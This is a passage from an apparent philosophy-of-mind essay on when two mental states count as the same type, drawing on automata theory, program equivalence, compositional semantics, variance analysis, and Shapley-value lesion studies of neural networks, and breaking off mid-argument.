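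Zhu had also argued that A and B look different only because Ben-Yami described them incompletely, leaving out, for instance, what their owners know about rain. Mili answers with two people, one blind from birth who hears the rain and one deaf from birth who sees it. We could describe the causes of both beliefs completely and still find little in common, though Mili concedes in a footnote that the two people would share some knowledge, such as how rain feels. This case is harder for Lewis's method, which relied on an input to distinguish the belief from the desire, because light from black clouds doesn't cause the blind person's belief. A theory that covers both people would have to include the claims that light causes the belief in anyone who can see and that sound causes it in anyone who can hear. That amendment seems fair, but each such condition takes the theory further from the platitudes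 that everybody knows.

### What two believers have in common

Much the same question came up again in 2026, when the journal *Studia Semiotyczne* published a special issue on Krzysztof Posłajko's book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024). Posłajko accepts that people have beliefs but denies that beliefs are "real" in a demanding sense that requires, among other things, objective similarity between states of the same type. In his example, an academic who studies American presidents and a distracted student with no interest in politicians both believe that John F. Kennedy went to Harvard. They would say and do very different things, and Posłajko sees no deep similarity between the facts that make the belief ascription true in each case.

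Horowitz, in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, replies that the two may behave differently because of their other beliefs about Kennedy. The relevant comparison is between what each one's belief about Harvard would contribute in combination with the same other beliefs and desires. If the two would still behave differently, a more detailed description would show that they have different beliefs, so the example does not compare two tokens of one type. If no more detailed description is correct, they share the relevant dispositions, and the states behind those dispositions are most probably alike in structure and function, whatever they are made of. Horowitz is not defending realism himself, since he thinks that no concrete thing has content.

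Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, asks how detailed the descriptions should be. He believed that Birmingham is north of Oxford before he visited either city, he believed it after he had visited both, and he still believes it now that his memories of England are fading. That could be one belief or three, and if the descriptions were detailed enough, no two people would share a belief. He also finds it circular to define beliefs by their causal profile and then claim that beliefs have a causal profile.

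This is a good objection to anyone who keeps subdividing beliefs until the behaviour matches, because then no case could count against the view. It has less force against a comparison that holds the accompanying states fixed, because the result could count against the view. If the academic and the student had the same desire to win a quiz and the same other beliefs about Kennedy, but only the student answered "Harvard", their beliefs about Harvard would differ in profile after all. But to match the student's other beliefs, the academic would have to lose most of what he knows about Kennedy, and he might lose the belief about Harvard too.

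Posłajko denies that he rules out functional similarities by definition. He argues that a functional kind can be natural if its members share more than the function that defines it. Predators apparently have many properties in common besides hunting other animals, whereas valves share nothing substantial except being valves. He thinks that people who share a belief are more like valves. In an example he takes from Crispin Wright, one person who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, while another may plunge in joyfully. Posłajko concludes that such believers share very little beyond saying that the sea is cold, or nodding when someone else says so.

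Refusing and plunging in belong to different columns, however, and the whole row includes much more than a nod. Posłajko could accept that believers share the row and still ask what else they share, because a long definition does not show that they have anything further in common. The most promising answer is that we can use a few cells of a row to predict others. Someone who has seen Anna pick up her umbrella, and knows that she wants to stay dry, may expect her to bring in the washing too. If such predictions are usually right, even when the accompanying desires are new, then classifying her state as a belief about rain gives us information beyond the cases we used to classify it. Posłajko agrees that the question is empirical, and thinks there is so far little evidence for such generalisations.

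## Sameness of state as interchangeability in every combination

Posłajko could not say whether his belief that Birmingham is north of Oxford was one belief or three, and nobody can say without a rule for when two states are the same. Profiles supply one. Let *C* be a collection of combinations, each of them a set of companion states and inputs. Two states *s* and *t* are interchangeable over *C* if, for every *c* in *C*,

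*f*(*s*, *c*) = *f*(*t*, *c*).

In words, replacing one state with the other changes no outcome in any of those combinations. If *C* contains every possible combination, *s* and *t* have the same profile, so the thesis implies that they are the same type of state.

In the umbrella example, the outcome is 1 if the woman goes out with the umbrella and 0 if she doesn't. She has one of three beliefs: that it will rain (*s*), that it will snow (*t*), or that a friend is waiting outside to collect the umbrella (*u*).

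| | *c*₁: wants to stay dry | *c*₂: wants to get wet | *c*₃: wants to stay dry and to lend nobody the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***s*: rain** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ***t*: snow** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ***u*: friend outside** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Over these three combinations, *s* and *t* are interchangeable, while *u* matches them only in *c*₁. In a fourth combination, *c*₄, she wants to stay dry but, as in the earlier example, wants even more to go sledging. If she expects rain, she takes the umbrella, but if she expects snow, she leaves the umbrella behind because she needs both hands for the sledge. So *f*(*s*, *c*₄) = 1 and *f*(*t*, *c*₄) = 0. Adding *c*₄ to the collection therefore means that *s* and *t* are no longer interchangeable, even though neither belief has changed.

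We therefore have to specify which combinations and outcomes we mean when we call two states interchangeable. If we also recorded which boots she puts on, rain and snow might already differ in *c*₁. Adding combinations or recording outcomes in more detail can reveal differences between states that used to match, but it can't remove a difference already found. A difference in one combination is enough to prove that two states are different, but we have to check every combination to prove that they are the same.

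### The same definition in other fields

Computer scientists and logicians arrived at this definition while working on other subjects. The simplest case is Block's machine, which tells whether the number of 1s it has received is odd or even. If one copy of the machine has received three 1s and another has received one, the two will give the same answers after any same number of further 1s, so the machine doesn't need to record which of the two histories it had.

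John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this observation into a theorem in 1957. A word is a string of input symbols, and a language is a set of words. An automaton recognises a language if it accepts exactly the words in it. As *A Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Register Automata and Symbolic Trace Languages* (2020) explains, two words *w* and *w*′ are equivalent if, for every continuation *v*, *wv* and *w*′*v* are either both in the language or both outside it. The theorem is that a finite automaton can recognise the language if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent words, and that the smallest deterministic one has exactly one state for each class. Recognising the strings with an odd number of 1s takes two states. No finite automaton can recognise the words that consist of some *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, because each number of *a*s belongs to a different class,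 and so there are infinitely many classes. For example, adding *bbb* to *aaa* gives a word in the language, but adding it to *aa* does not.

An automaton may have more states than it needs. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) gives an example in which the words *bab* and *abb* lead to two different states, although adding the same later input to both words never makes one acceptable and the other not. The smallest automaton merges such states, and we can build it by using the classes of equivalent words as its states. A functionalist would presumably count the two original states as one. But the states here are combined only with later inputs, so this result applies to total states rather than partial ones.

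For programs, the companion is the larger program that contains them. *Bialgebraic Reasoning on Higher-Order Program Equivalence* (2024) defines two programs as contextually equivalent if, whichever larger program we insert them into, either both of the resulting programs eventually stop or neither does. This test can also detect other differences between programs, because the larger program can turn them into a difference in stopping. For example, if one program gives the answer 7 and another gives 8, we can insert each into a larger program that runs forever if the answer is 7 and stops otherwise.

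Suppose two programs sort lists correctly, one quickly and one slowly. They may be equivalent in a language with no way to tell the time. Adding a clock to the language ends the equivalence, because a larger program can then run forever whenever sorting takes more than a second. The clock has the same effect as the sledge. According to the paper, a direct proof of equivalence can be very difficult because it has to cover all possible contexts, so much research goes into indirect methods of proof.

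Words are a closer parallel to partial states, since a word occurs together with other words. Hodges (2006), in *Architectural questions about theories of sentence and word meanings*, asks when two expressions make the same contribution to the sentences that contain them. A frame is a sentence with a gap, such as "The ___ is asleep". Two expressions have the same "fregean value", after Gottlob Frege, if they meet two conditions in every frame:

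- filling the gap with one gives a sentence if and only if filling it with the other does;
- whenever both give sentences, the two sentences have the same meaning.

The second condition is the definition we already have. The first covers a case that *f*(*s*, *c*) = *f*(*t*, *c*) leaves unclear, where a state cannot occur with certain companions at all, as in Minsky's round square. By analogy with Hodges, if *s* cannot occur with *c*, then *t* must not be able to either. This requirement can be strict. "Likely" and "probable" both fit "Rain is ___", but only "likely" fits "It is ___ to rain", so they differ in fregean value even if a dictionary defines each by the other. Westerståhl, in *On the Compositional Extension Problem*, calls the assumption that synonymous expressions belong to the same grammatical category interesting but not self-evident.

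Hodges proves that if two expressions have the same fregean value, so do any two longer expressions that differ only in containing one or the other. His proof uses the fact that when a longer expression sits in a frame, everything around the shorter one is also a frame, and expressions with the same value are interchangeable in every frame. The value of a longer expression therefore depends only on the values of its parts and how they are put together.

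He also shows that sentences can end up with values that draw finer distinctions than the meanings we started with. Suppose a sentence's starting meaning is the set of situations in which it is true. "Two and two make four" and "No bachelor is married" then start with the same meaning, because both are true in every situation. But "Ben doubts that two and two make four" may be true while "Ben doubts that no bachelor is married" is false. In that case the two original sentences get different values, because they contribute differently to longer sentences.

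An outcome can also be a verdict on whether an inference is good. *First-Order Implication-Space Semantics* (Hlobil 2026) extends a framework that Kaplan published in 2022 and that Hlobil and Robert Brandom took up in 2024. In one of its examples, a middle-aged man has chest pain radiating to his left arm, and we may infer that he is probably having a heart attack. The inference is no longer good if we learn that his ECG and cardiac enzymes are normal and that the pain gets worse when he breathes in or moves. What the premise about chest pain supports depends on the other premises, much as what a belief contributes depends on the states it is combined with.

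Leaving out some of the formal apparatus, let *I* be the set of good inferences, each written as a pair of a set of premises and a set of conclusions. The role of a sentence *a* as a premise depends on

{⟨*X*, *Y*⟩ : ⟨{*a*} ∪ *X*, *Y*⟩ is in *I*}.

*A Category-theoretic Reconstruction of Logical Expressivism* (2026) describes the role of a sentence *a* as a premise as the set of contexts that would be good implications if *a* were added. Each context is a pair of further premises *X* and conclusions *Y*, and *a* is added to the premises. If each context is a column in a table, this role is the list of columns in which *a* has a 1, and two sentences with the same list are interchangeable as premises. A sentence also has a role as a conclusion, and its content is the pair of roles. Including the role as a conclusion resembles the way a functional role includes whatever brings a state about.

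The definition can separate sentences that most people would count as equivalent. In classical logic, "He has chest pain" is equivalent to "He has chest pain, and his tests are either normal or not". Hlobil assumes that a premise of the form "A and B" supports the same conclusions as A and B as two separate premises, and that whatever follows from "A or B" follows from each of them. Chest pain alone supports the conclusion that he is probably having a heart attack. If the two sentences were interchangeable as premises, the longer one would support it too, and by Hlobil's assumptions, so would chest pain together with normal tests. That combination doesn't support it, so the two sentences have different roles.

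Hlobil supports the assumption about "or" with an example. If someone argues that it is Tuesday or Wednesday, so the post office is open, we can object that it closes on Wednesdays. He accepts the assumptions without trying to justify them. Doctors would surely draw the same conclusion from both sentences about the patient, which one could take as a reason to doubt the assumption about "or". Hlobil also leaves it to medicine and law to settle which inferences are good. Once we know that, we can use the framework to calculate roles, just as the umbrella table gives a profile only once we know what the woman would do.

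### States that lead to other states

The definition has a problem when outcomes include internal states, as they must if we are to tell Putnam's perfect actors from people who feel no pain. To check whether *f*(*s*, *c*) = *f*(*t*, *c*), we may need to know whether *s* and *t* lead to the same state, which is the kind of question we were trying to answer.

Partition refinement, a procedure from computer science, treats states as the same until it finds a difference between them. A kitchen timer, for example, might have four states. In states 1, 2 and 3 it has three, two and one minutes left and is silent (output 0). In state 4 it rings (output 1). Each minute it moves to the next state, until it reaches state 4 and stays there.

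1. Group the states by output alone. This gives {1, 2, 3} and {4}.
2. Check which group each state leads to. States 1 and 2 lead to states in {1, 2, 3}, but state 3 leads to {4}. Split off state 3, which gives {1, 2}, {3} and {4}.
3. Check again. State 1 leads to a state in {1, 2}, but state 2 now leads to {3}. This gives {1}, {2}, {3} and {4}.
4. Check once more. Nothing can split any further, so stop.

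All four states are different, although three of them have the same output. Each round compares the states one minute further ahead. States 1 and 2 differ because two minutes later the timer will be silent if it started in 1 and ringing if it started in 2. The procedure must end because a round that splits no group is the last, and four states allow at most three splits. It uses the grouping from the previous round to decide whether two resulting states are the same, so it needs no independent test.

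The same procedure shows why Block and Fodor thought that machine tables distinguish psychological states too finely. They imagined two people whose only difference is that, when they stub a toe, one will most probably say "damn" and the other "darn". If pain is a state in a machine table, the two pains are different types of state because they have different outputs. Any state that leads to one pain then also differs from any state that leads to the other, and so on back through the table.

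Suppose the timer goes back to state 1 after ringing instead of staying in state 4, and that a second timer differs only in buzzing instead of ringing. Grouping all eight states by output puts the ringing state and the buzzing state in groups of their own and the six silent states together. The first round separates the two states with one minute left, because one leads to ringing and the other to buzzing. The second round separates those with two minutes left, and the third those with three, so the timers have no states in common.

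Block and Fodor show that two deterministic machines share either all their states or none, provided that in each machine a path leads from every state to every other. Suppose the machines share one state. On any input, a shared state must lead both machines to a shared state. Since a path leads from the first state to every other, the machines share every state. Block and Fodor add that the argument extends to probabilistic machines, where even a small difference in one probability means that the machines share no states.

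Under the condition about paths, a difference in one state spreads only to states that can lead to it. The timer that stays in state 4 and one that also lights a lamp in state 1 differ in state 1 but share the other three, because nothing leads back to state 1. People are more like these timers, since an adult never returns to the total state she was in at the age of six. But this gives a defender of the table little help in containing the difference between "damn" and "darn", which still spreads to every state from which someone could go on to stub a toe.

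Partial states are a better remedy. If a habit of saying "damn" accompanies the pain rather than being part of it, both people's pains can have the same profile. Either pain would lead to "damn" when combined with one person's habit and to "darn" when combined with the other's. This works only if the habit could change while the pain stayed the same. If the difference lies in how the pain itself affects speech, the profiles still differ, and so do the profiles of states whose results include the pain.

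### Counting more states as the same

One could accept that hardly any two states are ever the same. Westerståhl describes a comparable move in linguistics. Someone who wants the meaning of every phrase to depend only on the meanings of its parts can always arrange it, by taking the new meaning of each expression to be the expression itself paired with its old meaning. But then no two expressions have the same meaning, and the requirement is met trivially. If no two states belonged to the same type, nothing we learned about one belief would apply to another. (Whether this would also stop people from sharing beliefs is a separate argument about content.)

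The simplest way to count more states as the same is to consider fewer combinations. This is often sensible. A garage can replace a camshaft with any part that works in that engine, whether or not it would work in a tractor. If we leave out *c*₄, expecting rain and expecting snow are interchangeable again. But then we can't predict what the woman will do on the day she wants to go sledging. We also need a reason for leaving out a combination beyond wanting to count the two states it distinguishes as one.

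Stopping partition refinement early causes a similar problem. After one round, states 1 and 2 of the original timer are in the same group. But state 1 leads back into that group and state 2 leads out of it, so someone who knew only the group could not tell which group came next or predict when the timer would ring.

Another option is to describe outcomes more coarsely, for example by recording only that both people swore. The trouble is that we can usually do this in several ways. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, discuss a circuit, originally Shagrir's, with two inputs and one output, each of which can be a low, medium or high voltage. The output controls a robotic arm. Its behaviour is easy to set out as a profile for each voltage on one input, with the voltage on the other input as companion:

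| | with low | with medium | with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **low** | low | medium | medium |
| **medium** | medium | medium | medium |
| **high** | medium | medium | high |

The medium row differs from the low row only in the first column and from the high row only in the last. If we count medium and high outputs alike as "the arm moves", the medium and high rows both become "moves, moves, moves". Those two voltages are then interchangeable, and the circuit computes OR, since the arm moves if either input is above low. If we leave the circuit unchanged but count low and medium outputs alike as "the arm stays still", low and medium are interchangeable instead, and the circuit computes AND, since the arm moves only if both inputs are high.

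Gualtiero Piccinini counts all the distinctions the system makes, so the circuit has three different voltages and computes neither OR nor AND. Fresco and colleagues doubt that a system always uses all its capabilities, and would look instead at the circuit's purpose in its wider surroundings. That may work for a robotic arm built for a purpose, but it makes sameness of state depend on something outside the profile.

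If there is no limit on how we group outcomes, even a bucket of water can have the states of a vending machine. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* takes this example from Peter Godfrey-Smith. The vending machine accepts 5c and 10c coins, charges 15c for a Coke and gives change, so it needs three states, for having received nothing, 5c or 10c. Each coin dropped into the bucket makes slightly different ripples. A designer who knew in advance which ripples every series of coins would produce could build a device that detects them and releases a Coke at the right moments. Many physically different conditions of the water would then count as "has received 5c", only because the designer had grouped their effects that way.

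Schiller proposes that two physical states of a system count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing how the system behaves or adjusting the device that reads its output. In an ordinary vending machine, we could swap two slightly different states that both count as having received 5c, but swapping two states of the bucket would produce ripples that the designer had not allowed for. Schiller's condition is interchangeability with the grouping of outcomes fixed before the test. Schiller applies it only to states of a single system or of systems built in much the same way. A computer made of tin cans and string might carry out the same computation as one made of silicon, but we could not swap their parts without changing the devices that connect them to inputs and outputs. The definition of interchangeability has the same limitation. It compares *f*(*s*, *c*)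 with *f*(*t*, *c*), where *c* is the same in both, so before we can compare a state of Anna's with a state of Ben's, we need to know which of his other states correspond to hers.

Block and Fodor suggest that scientific laws should determine which differences count. Elementary particles with different charges belong to different types because there are fundamental laws about charge. There are no such laws about distance from the North Pole, so differences in that distance don't put particles in different types. Similarly, if no psychological law distinguishes people who say "damn" from people who say "darn", we can ignore the difference. This is a good reason for choosing one grouping over another, and it doesn't depend on which states we hoped to count as the same. However, we can't complete the definition without a psychology that mostly doesn't exist yet, and psychologists will need a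 provisional grouping of states before they can look for its laws.

The last option is to tolerate small differences. Suppose that, in a certain combination, *s* leads the woman to take her umbrella 80 per cent of the time, *t* 84 and *u* 88, and that we ignore differences of up to five percentage points. Then *s* counts as the same as *t*, and *t* as the same as *u*, but *s* and *u* count as different. Sorting states into types requires that if *s* matches *t* and *t* matches *u*, then *s* matches *u*, which holds for exact interchangeability but not for approximate interchangeability. We could restore the types by dividing the scale into bands, but some almost identical states would then fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Small differences can also add up. A timer with a 1 per cent chance of stopping each minute is nearly the same, over one minute, as a timer that never stops, but it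 has about a 63 per cent chance of stopping within 100 minutes.

Instead of sorting states into types, someone could measure how far apart two profiles are. This keeps all the information, but it no longer settles whether two people have the same belief. Expressing the distance as a single number also requires deciding how much weight to give each combination, as does averaging a state's contribution.

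## Measuring what one part contributes

A single number can sometimes measure how much a state contributes to an outcome. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. If one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to divide a man's height into inches due to his genes and inches due to his environment.

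The two bricklayers' contributions are additive. Each man adds the same number of bricks whether or not the other turns up, so in the notation of profiles, *f*(*s*, *c*) − *f*(*s*′, *c*) is the same for every *c*. The man who mixes the mortar adds a good deal to the wall if there is a bricklayer and nothing if there isn't, so his contribution interacts with the bricklayer's. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas 2022) defends the everyday practice of calling one thing more of a cause than another, as when people ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. That question has a good answer if each factory's waste adds to the other's. If the two chemicals are harmless until they mix, the factories' contributions interact, as the mortar mixer's and the bricklayer's do.

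### Dividing the variation instead

Geneticists usually respond by asking about differences within a population instead of one individual's height. The analysis of variance divides those differences into a share for genotype, a share for environment, a share for the interaction between them and a random remainder. Lewontin objects that the shares depend on which genotypes and environments the population happens to contain. Suppose two varieties of a plant grow to these heights, in centimetres:

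| | Cool | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variety 1** | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| **Variety 2** | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Every field has equal numbers of both varieties. In one region, 80 per cent of the fields are mild, 10 per cent cool and 10 per cent hot. The average height there is 30 cm for each variety and at each temperature, so the analysis attributes all the variance to the interaction between variety and temperature. In another region, the plants respond to temperature in the same way, but 80 per cent of the fields are hot and the rest mild. Variety 1 averages 38 cm there and variety 2 averages 22 cm, and variety accounts for 80 per cent of the variance.

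Lewontin also points out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. In the mostly mild region, the variance in height (the average squared distance from the mean) is 20. If the farmers moved every plant into a hot greenhouse, temperature would no longer vary, but the variance in height would rise to 100.

He argues that geneticists should study the table itself, which he calls the norm of reaction. A genotype's norm of reaction corresponds to an internal state's profile, and averages over profiles have the same weakness. The belief that it will rain has the same profile in every town, but it makes a large average difference to how many people carry umbrellas in a town where most want to stay dry, and a small one in a town where people enjoy getting wet.

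The exception is an additive table, in which the difference between two varieties is the same at every temperature. Researchers often assume additivity because it is the simplest hypothesis, or because an analysis of some population found little interaction. Lewontin calls the first reason a prejudice and the second circular, since a restricted range of environments usually hides interaction. In the mostly hot region, for example, interaction accounts for only a fifth of the variance. Dobzhansky and Spassky raised fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures, and many of the resulting survival curves crossed.

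Even perfect additivity may not let us divide a whole outcome. Suppose one variety is always 10 cm taller than another, rich soil always adds 10 cm, and the shorter variety reaches 30 cm in poor soil. The taller variety in rich soil is then 50 cm tall. We can assign 10 cm to the variety and 10 cm to the soil, but we can't assign the other 30 cm to either, and we can't find out how to by growing a plant without soil or without genes. Elliott Sober's *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) contrasts such cases with a particle subject to both gravity and an electrical force. Each force has its own component, and physics provides a rule for adding them. Contributions in a profile are more like the differences between plants. They compare a state with whatever would have been present instead, so they depend on which alternative we choose.

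### Averaging over orders

The obvious way to measure a part's contribution is to remove it and see how much is lost. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. If either withdraws and the other still gives $1,000, the project isn't funded and all 15 units are lost. By this measure each donor contributed 15 units, so their contributions add up to 30, twice the benefit the project produced.

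Lloyd Shapley's solution, published in 1953 as a contribution to game theory, avoids this double counting. Imagine adding the parts one at a time, note how much the outcome changes when each part arrives, and average over all possible orders of arrival. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, write the Shapley value of part *i* as

γᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

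Here *n* is the number of parts, *v* gives the outcome for any group of parts, and *S* is the group already present when *i* arrives. The sum has one term for each of the *n*! orders. Alice contributes 0 if she comes first and 15 if she comes second, so her value is 7.5, as is Bob's.

Suppose a system scores 0 with no parts, 0 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 10 with both. If A is added first, A adds 0 and B adds 10. If B is added first, B adds 2 and A adds 8. Averaged over the two orders, A's value is 4 and B's is 6. Now suppose A\* replaces A, and the system scores 4 with A\* alone and 6 with A\* and B. A\* adds 4 in either order, so its average is also 4. The average therefore doesn't distinguish A, which adds to the score only when B is present, from A\*, which adds the same amount with or without B.

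The table adds three more cases. The last column is the interaction between the two parts, the amount by which A's contribution changes when B is present. It equals the outcome with both parts, minus the outcome with A alone, minus the outcome with B alone, plus the outcome with neither.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | A's value | B's value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
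| **A and B** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **A\* in place of A** | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Both needed** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| **Either is enough** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| **Exactly one (exclusive or)** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry are both needed before the woman takes her umbrella, so each gets half the credit for her taking it. Two spare keys to the same door also get half the credit each for opening it, because either key would be enough on its own.

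The last row is the rule for the ring of lamps. Lamp 3 contributes +1 to lamp 4 if lamp 5 is dark and −1 if lamp 5 is lit, and these average to 0. A lamp on the far side of the ring, which has no immediate effect on lamp 4, also scores 0. In *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, Sober and Papineau discuss a theory on which a positive causal factor, such as smoking for heart attacks, must raise the chance of the effect for at least one individual and lower it for none. Lamp 3 fails that test. But switching lamp 3 on or off always changes what lamp 4 does next, so neither the average of 0 nor the failed test shows that the two are unconnected.

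With three parts, the choice of weights also matters. A arrives first in two of the six orders, last in two, after only B in one and after only C in one. Its contributions in those four situations therefore have weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Giving each situation a weight of 1/4 would also produce an average, but the parts' values would not generally add up to the total, as they do with Shapley's weights. Those weights don't depend on how often each combination occurs, which is an advantage over shares of variance for understanding the system but a disadvantage for predicting what it will usually do.

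### Damaging parts in combination

Biologists commonly study what a part does by damaging it. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) note in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* that the vast majority of such studies damaged one part at a time, often with little visible effect. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) proposed damaging parts in many combinations and calculating each part's Shapley value. In this method, *v*(*S*) is how well the system performs when only the parts in group *S* are intact. They demonstrated the method on a neurophysiological model and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of a nervous system.

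Experiments on cats show why combinations matter. Cooling the posterior parietal cortex or the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, on one side of a cat's brain makes the animal neglect the opposite half of its visual field. Deactivating a structure on the other side as well reverses the deficit. James Sprague reported such an effect in 1966. Zavaglia and Hilgetag (2016), in *Causal functional contributions and interactions in the attention network of the brain*, analysed results for both structures on both sides, giving four parts and sixteen combinations. For turning towards something on the left, the two right-hand regions had the largest positive values, while the left-hand regions had negative ones. Some results were missing, so they had to predict them. The values were insensitive to gradual changes in the data, but changing the category of a result could alter them.

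Fakhar and Hilgetag studied an artificial network that they could damage as often as they liked. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections, wired by an evolutionary algorithm, and played the arcade game Space Invaders. It played poorly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human. They first disabled each neuron and each connection separately, running 512 trials of 16 games for each. They then estimated Shapley values by sampling 1,000 orderings of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which required about 70,000 different combinations of damage.

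In tests that damaged one neuron at a time, two input neurons seemed the most important, and disabling neuron 0 made little difference. But in tests that damaged one connection at a time, cutting a connection from neuron 0 to itself caused the worst loss. This is puzzling, because disabling neuron 0 also disables that connection and the neuron's ten others.

The explanation is that activity in neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. An input neuron labelled −4 excites neuron 0, and the loop from neuron 0 to itself holds it down. If we count normal play as 1 and a collapse as 0, a simplified profile looks like this:

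| | Input from −4 intact | Input from −4 cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Loop intact** | 1 | 1 |
| **Loop cut** | 0 | 1 |

Cutting the loop alone leaves nothing to restrain neuron 0, so the player freezes. Cutting the input alone, or cutting both, is harmless. If only these two connections are considered, the loop's Shapley value is ½ and the input's is −½. Fakhar and Hilgetag also averaged over damage to all the other connections, and estimated a high positive value for the loop and a large negative one for the input, which had seemed hardly to matter when it was cut alone.

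Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value. Since removing it from the intact network did so little, that value must come from combinations in which other neurons were already missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that damaging one element at a time gave biased results. That seems a little too harsh, because single lesions correctly measured what an otherwise intact network loses. But it would be a mistake to infer from them that neuron 0 plays no part in how the network works. Measuring how lesions changed the correlations between neurons' activity would not have corrected that mistake. Single lesions that lowered the score more also disrupted those correlations more, so the two measures agreed with each other, but neither matched the Shapley values.

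The input from neuron −4 also has a negative value in their analysis, but cutting that connection in the intact network makes no particular difference. To find the reason, they had to look at pairs of connections. Of all the pairs, the loop and this input had the strongest positive interaction. The interaction estimates used only 100 orders, and the number of reversals they found depended on a cut-off that they admit was arbitrary.

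Researchers cannot assign brain damage to people in this systematic way, so they use the damage that strokes have already caused. In *Use of multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in lesion studies of functional networks*, Ofir-Geva, Meilijson and colleagues apply the method to weakness of the arm and hand. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (2016) maps each patient's stroke onto 16 regions of a brain atlas, which allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of damaged and intact regions. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025) uses 150 areas, plus one part for the rest of the brain in case the chosen areas leave something out. Each patient provides one of about 3 × 10⁴⁵ possible combinations.

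The values therefore depend mostly on predictions for combinations that no patient has. Strokes also follow the blood supply, so they tend to damage neighbouring areas together. If two areas were always damaged in the same patients, estimates of their separate contributions would depend entirely on the prediction method. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest running the full set of combinations on artificial networks with brain-like connections, then testing the predictions in living brains.

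*Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units* (Dixit et al., 2025) extends the method to much larger artificial networks, including image generators and Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with tens of billions of parameters. Each unit gets a separate Shapley value for every element of the output, such as every pixel of an image, rather than one value for the network's overall performance. A unit that brightens one corner and darkens another therefore no longer appears to contribute nothing. This keeps far more detail about outcomes, but each value still averages over combinations of other units. If a pixel depends entirely on an exclusive-or between two units, both could get a value of 0 for that pixel.

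### Spare parts and damaged systems

Sampling makes the calculation possible but doesn't solve the problem with averages. For 19 neurons there are 19 Shapley values and 171 pairwise interactions, but 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations. Only the full set of outcomes for these combinations is guaranteed to preserve everything in the profile. When a few interactions are strong and many are negligible, as in the Space Invaders network, the pairwise interactions may be enough to show what to examine further. In a system where many parts interact at once, even a complete list of pairwise interactions could miss important effects.

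Backup parts cause a different problem. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024) compares a brain to an orchestra, in which the remaining string players usually cover for one who leaves. Removing one player at a time would suggest that no string player matters. Shapley values correct this by also measuring the effect of removing a player when most of the others are already gone. But because the players share the credit, each may still have a small value even though the orchestra needs the section. Discovering that the section is essential requires treating the strings as a single part, so someone must already suspect that they belong together. The paper adds that a Shapley value describes a player's contribution to the whole performance but doesn't show when the player contributed.

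In living brains, other parts may also change their behaviour after an injury, even parts with no direct connection to the damaged one, which clinicians call diaschisis. Fakhar and Hilgetag's network had fixed connection strengths, so it could not learn to compensate, but disabling one neuron still altered activity elsewhere. The more parts researchers remove, the less the remaining system resembles the one they set out to explain, and the Shapley value gives a part's contribution when all other parts are absent as much weight as its contribution when they are all present.

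Unusual conditions can still be informative. Sakurai and colleagues, in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, studied a connection between two neurons that sea slugs use for swimming. Its strength varied from one animal to another, but healthy animals all performed the same number of body flexions. After a lesion removed about half of the connections between the two neurons, some animals swam almost normally and others were severely impaired. Adding computer-generated connections changed the degree of impairment. Connections of different strengths were therefore interchangeable in healthy slugs, at least in their effect on the number of flexions, but not in combination with the lesion.

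All these experiments remove a part, but a belief is a state of some part of a person. If Anna did not believe that it would rain, she would normally believe something else about the weather or have no view, and the neurons behind the belief would still be working. Silencing those neurons may therefore measure how much she depends on them more than what the belief contributes. Putting the same neurons in a different state would come closer to comparing *f*(*s*, *c*) with *f*(*s*′, *c*).

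## How recombining states explains flexible behaviour

A state is useful in more than one situation because its contribution changes with the states it combines with, though this also makes the contribution hard to measure. The belief that it will rain leads a woman who wants to stay dry to take her umbrella. If she buys a water butt tomorrow, the same belief can lead her to take the lid off it to collect rain, which she has never done before. Behaviour is flexible in this sense if it tends to achieve the system's goal when the system faces a new combination of goal and circumstances.

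Suppose a courier works in a town whose streets form a grid, delivering from any of ten depots to any of ten shops. She could memorise 100 routes, one for each pairing, or she could memorise the 20 positions of the depots and shops and subtract the depot's position from the shop's. From a depot at (2, 1) to a shop at (5, 3), she goes three blocks east and two blocks north. Her belief about which depot she is at and her goal of reaching a certain shop are then separate states, and the subtraction combines any such belief with any such goal. When an eleventh shop opens, she has one more position to learn instead of ten more routes, and she can find her way there from a depot she has never used. If there were three factors with ten options each, she would have 30 items to learn instead of 1,000 combinations.

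The argument from flexible behaviour to separate states runs as follows.
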